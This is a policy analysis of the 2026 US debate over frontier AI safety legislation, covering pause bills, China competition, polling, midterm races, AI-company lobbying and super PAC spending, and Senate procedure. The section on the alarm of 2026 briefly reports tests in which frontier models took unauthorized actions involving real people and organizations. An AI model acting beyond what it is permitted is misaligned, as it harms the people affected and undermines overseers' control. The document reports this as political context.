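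Even supporters of a pause want it for different reasons. In spring 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez released a bill to stop data center construction until Congress had made AI safe, shared out its profits and protected electricity customers. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* noted that the bill never defined "safe". The article also warned that environmental and labor groups have larger lobbies than people worried about catastrophe, so the coalition may give up frontier safety first when it has to bargain.

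Many Democrats also had a reason to wait. In June, House Democrats were reluctant to give Republicans a legislative win before the midterms, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The article added that Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical of the Obernolte-Trahan draft too. By September, Democrats expected to control at least one chamber within four months. They could bargain with Cruz and Johnson immediately or let their own committee chairs write a bill in January. Waiting appealed to members who thought a few months' delay was safe, but it should have appealed less to those who took the warnings literally.

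### Would regulation lose a race with China?

Republican leaders often say that a safety law would help China. Johnson told CNN that "China will overlap" the United States if the government begins to regulate AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Trump made a similar argument the same weekend, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*).

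The argument is that the country with the best AI will gain a large economic and military advantage, that rules would slow American companies, and that Chinese companies would not slow down in return. One supporter, Adam Kovacevich, who runs the center-left technology industry group Chamber of Progress, cites the Chinese government's investments as evidence of China's ambition. But Johnson, Cruz and Trump did not estimate how much any particular requirement would delay an American developer, and the case against a narrow bill depends on that estimate.

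The burden on American companies varies greatly between bills. Sanders's proposed pause would stop large American training runs but not Chinese ones, so competition with China is a strong argument against it. An incident report takes some staff time. Warner's bill falls in between. If a lab had a model ready for release on March 1, 45 days of government access would delay the release until April 15. Trump's voluntary framework already allows up to 30 days, so the extra delay for participating companies might be only about two weeks.

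Johnson said in September that the country could not have "a moratorium" on AI development. This answers Sanders but doesn't explain why Congress should not require companies to report dangerous failures.

Supporters of regulation also reply that countries share the risks. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, the disease would spread beyond the country that built the model. Security requirements could also help the United States compete, because a developer that guards its model weights badly may lose them to a Chinese rival. These arguments support security and testing requirements better than they support a long pause, which could leave China with the most capable models.

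China's economic planning agency said on November 3 that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese outlet ifeng reported. The plan undermines the claim that only Americans would face regulation. But China has not said how strictly it would treat its leading developers, and its rules may serve political control as much as safety. Anthropic researcher Justin Curl has suggested that the Chinese Communist Party worries less about AI safety because it has stronger means of control, according to Hashim and Irwin.

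On September 23, Senators Ben Ray Luján and Chris Van Hollen urged Trump to negotiate with China on standards for developing, testing and using frontier models, Keith reported. An agreement would weaken the argument that only one country would slow down, though negotiators would need a way to check that both countries complied. Congress could pass an incident-reporting law without waiting for a treaty.

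Worry about China has helped some AI measures in Congress. Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions to the defense bill. But the Trump administration's policy is hard to reconcile with its warnings. According to Lau and colleagues, licensing records showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia said it later halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. If delivered, hundreds of thousands of advanced chips would probably help Chinese developers more than a rule requiring American developers to report accidents.

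The public seems to want both safety and a lead over China, so politicians on either side can cite polls that support them. In a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on September 16–18, most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, but they also wanted to slow development rather than stop it (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)). In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose, and about eight in ten preferred a careful approach, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

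### What the alarm of 2026 changed

Alarm first rose after OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack in July. Anthropic reported a similar scare. Luján also cited tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which frontier models took unauthorized actions involving real people and organizations. The July incident added urgency to the AI Kill Switch Act, but activity increased more in September, after the warning Jacob Coxon gave when he left Anthropic spread widely online.

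The day after Coxon left, Luna proposed the special session, Khanna called for an agency, and Van Hollen called for urgent talks with China. Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI about the hack. Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser, told Hindustan Times that most politicians had never heard directly from an AI researcher. That may help explain why Coxon's resignation affected them more than a company's technical disclosure had.

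On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down in making their models more capable. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk agreed within hours. Their support made it harder to dismiss concern about AI as hostility to the industry. But David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, replied that the companies could slow down without the government's permission. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, doubted that companies heading for enormous stock market listings would put safety ahead of their share price.

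The warnings also became partisan. Cruz and Sacks shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that support liberal causes. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports Trump's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Coxon said the decision to leave was personal. Republicans who distrusted Coxon could now ignore the warning, even though OpenAI itself had disclosed the July incident.

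Congress had little time to turn any of this into law. When members returned on September 14, the House had four working days left before the campaign. A group of House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards, but he refused to rush. Congress enacted none of the new frontier safety proposals before the November 3 elections.

The alarm did change what members of Congress were willing to say and propose. Cruz, who had supported the moratorium on state laws in 2025, was calling AI "scary stuff" on daytime television and negotiating over catastrophic risk. Members also introduced more bills, with more Republican sponsors.

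### Why some crises produce laws

John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that major legislation becomes likely when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and favorable politics come together. He called such an opportunity a policy window, and it usually closes quickly. In September 2026, the problem was widely recognized and Congress had plenty of proposals, but it had not agreed on a text, and Johnson did not want to legislate.

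Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) found that sudden harmful events, such as oil spills, have more influence when organized groups are ready to use them. In March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil along the coast of Alaska. Congress had already spent more than a decade on bills about liability for such spills, and preemption of state law was one of the obstacles. Seventeen months after the spill, President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act, which let states keep stricter liability rules.

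Congress can fail to pass a measure even when a crisis has produced overwhelming public support for it. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a school in Newtown, Connecticut, in December 2012, polls found that roughly nine in ten Americans supported background checks for more gun sales. In April 2013, a bipartisan Senate proposal to expand those checks got 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

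The AI incidents of July 2026 caused no known deaths and no visible damage like that of an oil spill. Schatz said senators should return to Washington if a catastrophic event occurred before the elections. A worse incident might well bring them back, but they would still have to agree on who tests models and what happens to state laws. If a bill prompted by the July hack took as long as the oil law, it would reach the president in about December 2027, so the lack of a law now doesn't prove that public alarm has failed to produce one.

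### How many people worry, and how much it affects their vote

Polls measure how common a view is more easily than how much people care about it. Three surveys found widespread concern about AI: an AP-NORC survey covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and a Politico survey described in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026).

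Other polls compared AI with the rest of voters' concerns. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites two, one by the New York Times and Siena and one by Gallup. The figures for NBC's exit poll come from Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026).

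| Poll | Who answered | Question, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September | US adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| AP-NORC, September | US adults | How important is it that the government keep AI under human control? | About 80% extremely or very important |
| Quinnipiac, Sept 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Does future AI's potential threat to human survival concern you? | 73% concerned |
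| Quinnipiac, Sept 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards? | 86% in support |
| Politico, Sept 13–15 | 2,064 adults, online | Should AI development pause to reduce risks? | 48% yes, 31% no, 22% unsure |
| New York Times/Siena, October | Voters | What matters most in your vote for Congress? | Less than 1% AI and data centers |
| Gallup, autumn | Voters | How important are these 11 issues? | AI and data centers came tenth |
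| NBC exit poll, November | 79,668 voters | How important were AI and data centers to your vote? | 56% crucial or major, including 23% crucial |

The size of the AI vote depends heavily on how the question is asked. In the New York Times/Siena poll, fewer than 1% of respondents named AI and data centers as their top issue, which would be fewer than 2,500 people in a House race with 250,000 voters. In the NBC exit poll, 23% called the subject crucial, which would be 57,500 people in the same race. Respondents could call several issues crucial, and AI still came last of the five, far behind government corruption at 90% and the cost of living at 89%.

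Democrats and Republicans also differ less in their concern about AI than in their support for a remedy. In the Politico poll, 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Democratic voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 58% of Democratic voters wanted a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters. AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

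Voters also show no clear preference for Congress as the regulator. In the Fox poll, 28% preferred the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. About four in ten adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI. In September, 71% of people in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, but they may still choose a candidate based on other issues, such as grocery prices.

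### Did AI decide the midterms?

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, also said AI was not a defining issue, though it was on many voters' minds. Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute took the opposite view, telling Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

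The best evidence that AI helped Democrats concerns data centers. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) presents an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed building a data center in their community. Opponents were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. Because this is a correlation with voting plans, measured more than two months before the elections, it can't show how many people changed their vote.

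The August survey is also poor evidence of demand for a frontier safety law. When the researchers asked why people opposed data centers, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. NBC's question also combined AI with data centers, so someone worried about noise from a nearby data center could give the same answer as someone worried about biological weapons.

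Where voters could decide on data centers directly, they mostly chose limits, siding against the industry in 40 of 41 local contests. In June, the president of Utah's Senate lost his primary after championing a huge AI campus. Congressional Republicans have less reason to fear that voters will punish them over audits and incident reports. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a new data center in their own area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

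## How AI companies influence the outcome

Few voters chose a member of Congress based on frontier AI safety in 2026, but a handful of companies could gain or lose a great deal from a law on it. These companies can lobby members, pay for campaigns, supply expertise, make promises that seem to remove the need for a law, and write their own bills. They also disagree with each other, so more political spending by AI companies does not always mean more opposition to a safety bill.

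### Lobbying

Companies that lobby Congress must report their spending every quarter. For July to September 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million, slightly more than the other three together.

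*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, puts combined lobbying spending by Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.5 million, up 61% from a year earlier. The three figures above add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods, so comparisons are rough.

AI companies' lobbying has grown in both spending and number of lobbyists. Anthropic spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of 2023, the year it first registered to lobby, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Its quarterly spending has since grown about fortyfold. Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* reports that four years ago Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists. In the second quarter of 2026, by Issue One's count, those three companies, Alphabet, Meta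 and Microsoft paid for 324 lobbyists, or about three for every five members of Congress.

Much of AI companies' lobbying has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Anthropic's latest filing covers children's online safety, chip exports and who pays for data centers' electricity. OpenAI discussed safety oversight and cybersecurity tests, but also antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), summarizing a Financial Times report, lists the release of new models, data centers and the publication of model parameters as the main issues. Spending totals also don't show whether a company supported or opposed a bill.

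### Campaign money

Two networks of super PACs dominated AI-related political spending in the midterms. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it stays independent of the candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, generally opposes AI regulation. It described its goal as a "clear, and consistent national regulatory framework" (Leading the Future, 2025). Its affiliate Build American AI announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a federal law that would preempt state ones (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Public First, which supports stricter oversight, started a few months after Leading the Future to counter it.

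By October 29, 2026, Leading the Future had received about $125.79 million in contributions, according to Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election*. More than 99% of that came from one investment firm and four people. The firm, Andreessen Horowitz, gave $50 million, and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each.

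Public First Action, part of the rival network, had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit that received its money from spending it on elections. The nonprofit can still use the money for other work, which may free other donors' money for campaigns.

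The figures in the next table come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit. Public First reported its own spending figure.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates it backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |
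| Success rate | 85% | 59% |

Of these two networks, the one that favors regulation spent more, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was wrong about them when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". His claim is better supported if the comparison includes donations made for other reasons. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in total, mainly to Republicans. Elon Musk, whose businesses include xAI, spent more than $445 million. But donors like these have many interests, so their gifts are weak evidence of what they want from an AI law.

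### How the candidates did

The success rates make Leading the Future look more effective than it was, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won anyway. By late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to Sledge. The contested races are more informative, though there are few of them. The table combines figures from NDTV Profit, Miller and colleagues, and White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

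| Race | Money from AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First spent $15 million for Alex Bores; Leading the Future spent $8 million against | Bores lost |
| North Carolina, Democratic House primary | Public First spent more than $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won narrowly |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's network spent more than $4.1 million for Republican Darline Graham | Graham lost |
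| Colorado 8th District | Public First's network spent $600,000 against Republican Gabe Evans | Evans lost to Democrat Manny Rutinel |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First's network spent $960,000 for Republican Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future spent $509,000 for Republican Laurie Buckhout in the primary | Buckhout lost in November |

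Bores had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and WYSU (2026) described his primary as part of a "proxy war" over federal AI regulation. Sledge calculates that the two networks spent $21.3 million on this race, about 42% of their total primary spending. Bores lost even though the side supporting regulation spent nearly twice as much as the other side, so spending alone can't explain the result.

The victory also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) found that the network had reported no new donations for the third quarter. Even so, the network had raised more than twice its reported election spending, so it may have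 tens of millions of dollars left for the next fight.

Winning candidates don't always do what their supporters want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Public First, which favors regulation, helped elect Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote major AI laws in Colorado and California. Both had supported regulation long before they received the money, so Public First helped elect experienced legislators who already agreed with it.

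### Expertise, promises and draft bills

Members of Congress need information from AI companies, which know more than anyone else about their unreleased models. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that House Democrats planned from the start for their AI commission to develop expertise "in partnership" with companies and others. Foushee, who co-chairs that commission, was among Public First's main beneficiaries. This shows how the same few companies can reach one member in several ways, though not that she traded her views for support. Congress would depend less on the companies for information if independent researchers had access to the models.

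Companies can also weaken the case for a law by doing part of what it would require, as they did in the voluntary accord of September 2026. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give the government's testing institute access to new models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had made similar agreements by June 2026. Opponents can argue that a testing law would repeat these agreements, while supporters can reply that a company may leave an agreement when a test becomes inconvenient. The five companies would also spend less to comply with such a law, because they have already set up much of the process under these agreements.

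A company that drafts a bill can choose the definitions and thresholds that everyone else argues about. Anthropic did this with its safety bill. The bill requires a court order to halt a model, which favors developers, but outsiders can read the clause and object to it. They couldn't do that if a lobbyist had suggested it in a private meeting.

### What companies and employees have asked for

OpenAI published its strategy paper on June 2, 2026, the day Trump signed Order 14409. According to The Decoder, OpenAI asked for a binding national framework with mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release, independent audits and whistleblower protection. These proposals went well beyond Trump's voluntary system, though mandatory testing is a weaker safeguard if CAISI can't stop a release.

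In April, Tech Oversight, a group critical of the industry, listed OpenAI with Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft as pushing for a blanket ban on state AI laws. In May, policy analysts quoted by Broadband Breakfast said that large technology firms were lobbying harder for a single national system. OpenAI could consistently want both federal preemption of state laws and a federal testing law, as parts of one bargain. But if Congress overrode state laws first, companies would have less reason to help pass the testing law.

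*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Amodei published in November, outlines a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs and government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but the law would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Investors have moved into politics quickly. Andreessen Horowitz first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent $120,000 in the third quarter of that year. The firm and its founders have since given $100 million to Leading the Future. David Sacks, another investor, backs Innovation Council Action. In April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the group planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose. Irwin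 and colleagues found that the group's directors include executives of Sacks's investment firm.

Chipmakers have a different interest because they sell to competing developers. Incident reports would hardly affect Nvidia's sales, while a long pause in large training runs could reduce demand for its chips. Nvidia's best-documented fight in Congress has been over exports to China, which is weak evidence of how it would respond to an audit bill. On December 3, Senator Elizabeth Warren predicted that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, might keep opposing "meaningful regulations on his business", according to the Associated Press. But Warren is a critic of Nvidia, and the company's own comments on a bill would be better evidence.

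Developers that publish their models' weights can't recall copies that other people have downloaded, so a law requiring a kill switch could be impossible for them to follow in full, even if it is easy for OpenAI. A small developer may need a different rule from OpenAI even if it has the same safety goals.

Employees also sometimes disagree with their employers. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for a particular bill, so the letter does not count as an endorsement of the FRONTIER Act, but it shows that some people in the industry want the government involved. Brockman's withdrawn donation suggests that employees can also change what a company's leaders do.

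### Does the industry block safety laws?

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that the industry's political spending drowns out the public and that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for. The center, which wants tighter campaign finance rules, counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms. These donations show that the donors wanted influence, but they don't show whether the donors got it. The total also includes Anthropic's money, much of which went to people who want more regulation.

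Better evidence of the companies' influence would be a bill that had enough votes to pass but lost them after companies objected, with drafts showing which clauses were removed. Congress has not yet had a frontier safety bill like this. The closest case is the chip-export measure it dropped in 2025, but the White House also opposed that, so Nvidia's lobbying may not have been decisive.

Companies have also lost when they lobbied hard. Large technology firms backed the proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, and Minkin reported that eight of them spent a combined $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of that year. The Senate rejected the moratorium almost unanimously. This defeat offers supporters of a safety law only limited reassurance, because the companies were trying to pass a measure. Blocking a bill is easier, since its opponents need to win at only one stage.

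Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the elections that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. If all 56 Democrats supported a safety bill in January, its opponents would have to keep 41 of the other 44 senators on their side to sustain a filibuster. They would not have to persuade the public or even most of the Senate. They could also settle for weakening the bill, which outsiders would find harder to notice than a defeat.

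A bill can also fail when big companies support it. In 2024, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill to establish the AI Safety Institute by law. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it, Transformer reported, but Congress never passed it. Industry opposition therefore can't fully explain the lack of a federal law. But the bill would have required almost nothing of those companies, so its failure is little evidence of how they would respond to binding audits. The endorsements also don't show how hard each company pushed for a vote.

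Pro-AI spending may also deter lawmakers from sponsoring bills at all. Bores's defeat was an obvious warning, yet Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month, and more members introduced bills in September. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, told Bloomberg that lawmakers now fear voters on this issue more than they fear pro-AI spending. No deterrent effect is visible so far, but nobody can count the bills that members decided not to write.

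### Do the leading labs want rules that shut out rivals?

Sacks makes almost the opposite accusation. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning the use of regulation to serve a company instead of the public. Ted Cruz made an early version of the argument at the committee meeting on the 2024 bill, when he said that well-connected AI entrepreneurs were exaggerating the dangers of their products and then asking the government to save them from themselves.

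Safety laws can favor large AI companies because a fixed compliance cost takes up a smaller share of their revenue. If complying with an audit law costs $5 million a year, that is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company with $50 billion and 5% for one with $100 million. Large companies can also hire lawyers who help write the detailed rules. The Decoder suggested that mandatory testing before release would favor well-funded firms such as OpenAI and could push cheap Chinese open models out of the US market.

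A clause that burdens smaller rivals but adds little safety would be strong evidence that large AI companies are using regulation to hold back competitors, particularly if a leading lab fought to keep the clause after someone offered a cheaper alternative. The fact that large companies can afford a rule is not enough. An antitrust exemption would also deserve scrutiny. OpenAI has lobbied for antitrust protection when competitors share information. Such protection could help companies warn each other about dangerous behavior, but if Congress drafted the exemption too broadly, it could also help them coordinate against newcomers.

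The current bills are mostly evidence against Sacks's suspicion. The FRONTIER Act would put its heaviest duties on the companies he suspects, and it would exempt the $100 million company from the yearly audit unless that company also spent heavily on AI. Anthropic's draft is harder to interpret because it would also cover rich labs with few sales, some of which compete with Anthropic.

Amodei's 60-day waiting period would hold back whichever lab was ahead. A rival two months behind could finish its own model in that time, though it would then face the same wait. The argument about regulatory capture applies more strongly to the power to block training, since officials could use it against newcomers while letting established labs continue. Whether that happened would depend on who made the decision, what evidence they needed and whether a company could appeal, and a broad outline can't settle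 those details.

The leading labs also don't behave much like a cartel. OpenAI's president and Anthropic financed opposing political networks, which spent more on Bores than on any other candidate. This is evidence against a shared plan, but it doesn't guarantee a fair bill, because the labs may still agree on some clause that hurts everyone else.

A lab might also want a statute because it would make government action more predictable. In June, a Commerce Department directive barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. The company couldn't check users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. It says it had about 90 minutes' warning, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). A law with published standards, deadlines and appeals would protect a developer from such surprises, even if it cost the developer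 money and didn't keep out rivals.

Sacks defended the administration in that dispute. In November he warned that a federal department approving frontier models would lead to a "surveillance and censorship state". This concern is separate from regulatory capture and needs a different remedy. Exempting small companies through thresholds would reduce the risk of capture but would not stop officials from censoring a large company. To prevent censorship, a bill would need to limit testing to listed physical and cyber dangers and let courts overturn decisions based on a model's opinions.

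Personal investments don't make Sacks wrong about regulatory capture or Amodei wrong about the dangers of AI. A company can profit from a rule that also makes people safer. Members of Congress therefore learn more by asking what each clause does, and whether a cheaper one would work as well, than by trying to judge whether an executive is sincere.

### How to read a company's endorsement

An endorsement is useful only if it identifies a specific text. "We support federal safety standards" could refer to Amodei's outline, OpenAI's testing plan or a voluntary guideline. A letter supporting a numbered bill is more useful, especially if the company lists the changes it wants and says whether it would still support the bill without them. The date also matters. A company that endorsed the FRONTIER Act in July supported a bill that would restrict state laws, and it may dislike Trahan's revision.

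When an AI company backs a federal bill, what it is supporting often depends on how far the bill would override state law. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that Democratic proposals in 2027 will treat federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed, which would be a harder test of companies' support. Maria Cantwell wants enforceable standards and independent audits before release. Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would leave state law in place and let people sue developers when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person. A company that backs binding rules only if they replace state ones may find neither proposal acceptable.

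Committee members can also compare the company's letter with what its trade associations tell them. Associations often speak for members with different interests, so a mismatch isn't proof of bad faith. But a company that sincerely supports a bill can say publicly that its association doesn't speak for it on that subject, and can ask the association to stop lobbying against the bill. Committee members can also compare the letter with executives' donations, which are personal but still affect who sits in Congress. If OpenAI endorsed an audit bill in 2027 while its president funded ads against the bill's sponsors, a committee chair would have good reason to ask which would continue after the markup, the endorsement or the ads.

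## Getting a floor vote and a signature

After a committee approves a bill, its sponsors still need floor time in both chambers, passage of identical text in each, and the president's signature. Bills that most members support often fail at this stage because opponents can block them just by making a vote take too long.

### What one senator can do

Before Senate leaders try to pass a bill by unanimous consent, they usually check whether any senator objects. A senator who objects can place a hold, an informal practice that often takes the form of a letter telling leaders the senator's views on the bill (Congressional Research Service, *“Holds” in the Senate*, 2017). Holds work because senators can filibuster or refuse consent, according to an earlier Congressional Research Service report (2007). The majority leader may ignore a hold, but must then find the floor time to overcome it.

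Even if an AI bill has 60 votes throughout, one senator who resists at every step can make its passage take seven working days. Suppose the leader tries to bring up the bill on a Monday. The leader files a motion to end debate on whether to take it up, and the Senate votes on that motion on Wednesday. Opponents can then use up to 30 more hours, which takes the Senate into Thursday. The leader files a second motion, to end debate on the bill itself, and the Senate votes on it the following Monday. After another 30 hours, the bill passes on Tuesday.

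Once the Senate has voted to end debate, it needs unanimous consent to turn to other business, according to a Congressional Research Service report on nominations. A leader may therefore decide that a popular AI bill isn't worth a week of floor time that could go to judges or the budget.

In the House, bills usually stall because the majority's leaders choose not to schedule a vote. The two chambers can also support the same idea but never agree on a text. In 2024, the Senate passed a package containing the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3, but the House did not pass it (Duball, 2026, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*).

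### The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024

Most of these problems affected the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have required very little of anyone. Maria Cantwell, who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the bill in April 2024 with Republican Todd Young of Indiana. It would have given a permanent legal basis to the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up without a statute.

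The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024 Section-by-Section Summary* describes an institute that would research and test AI systems and help companies develop voluntary standards. The bill gave NIST, the institute's parent agency, no new enforcement power, and its testing program did not require anyone to disclose information. The bill also included laboratory testbeds, prize competitions and an international coalition on AI standards. U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) lists four Republicans, four Democrats and one independent as sponsors by the end of the year.

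The committee first planned to consider the bill at a markup in May but pulled it, according to DLA Piper (2024). Axios reported that by late July the committee had delayed the markup several times because of policy disputes and scheduling conflicts. Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, had filed dozens of amendments, which could have taken up hours of other senators' time. One amendment, which had no cosponsors, would have replaced the whole bill with a ten-year moratorium on the AI rules in Biden's executive order and similar documents.

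At the markup on July 31, Cruz said the bill and several others would expand Biden's order. He also warned that the bill would let officials bring European-style regulation into the United States through international agreements. Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* reported Cantwell's reply that the order was not in any of the bills and that such agreements were not binding.

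Cruz was right only in that a statute would have preserved the institute if a later president revoked Biden's order. The bill would not have made Biden's reporting rules permanent, and its standards were voluntary. The Trump administration later kept the institute anyway, under the name CAISI.

The committee voted 14 to 12, along party lines, to reject Cruz's amendment to rescind Biden's order. Young apparently voted with Cruz, but he was the only Republican to oppose another Cruz amendment, which would have required Congress to approve international AI agreements. Cruz won some changes. According to Transformer, one required the president to forbid agency guidance that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way". That could have made the bill harder for Democrats to support on the floor.

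The committee then approved the bill by voice vote. Members call out "aye" or "no" and nobody records individual votes, so the approval is weak evidence of how many members would help the bill later.

The House Science Committee approved its own version, also by voice vote, on September 11. The committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the supporters. The House bill left out the testbeds, prizes and international work, and it renamed the institute. It authorized $10 million, which Democrat Zoe Lofgren thought far too little and the Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, called "more than enough". Democratic staff told FedScoop that negotiators could settle the differences in a conference committee (*Legislation to codify NAIRR, authorize safety body among nine AI bills passed*), but the bills never reached one.

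### How the 2024 bill died

After the November election, sponsors tried to attach the bill to the annual defense authorization. Jay Obernolte, who wrote the House version, told NOTUS he was "highly confident" that at least part of it would advance. Chuck Schumer and Speaker Mike Johnson had also been working on an AI package to include in must-pass legislation.

The final text of the defense bill came out on December 7 without it. Axios attributed the failure to a few Republican senators, including Cruz, who was about to chair the Commerce Committee. After the election, Senate Republicans had little reason to hurry, because they would control both chambers and the White House within weeks.

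On December 18, Congress passed the defense bill, whose AI provisions mainly directed defense agencies to start pilot programs, according to Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024). That day, Cantwell also formally reported the Future of AI Innovation Act to the Senate, and it became number 725 on the calendar, according to FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). This was 20 weeks after the committee vote, and the bill lapsed when the Congress ended 16 days later.

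Nobody tested whether the bill had 60 votes. Democrats and allied independents held 51 seats, so with its four Republican cosponsors the bill might have started with 55 votes. Its industry support could probably have won five more. But a contested vote would have taken about a week of floor time, and a quick vote late in the session needed every senator's consent, including Cruz's.

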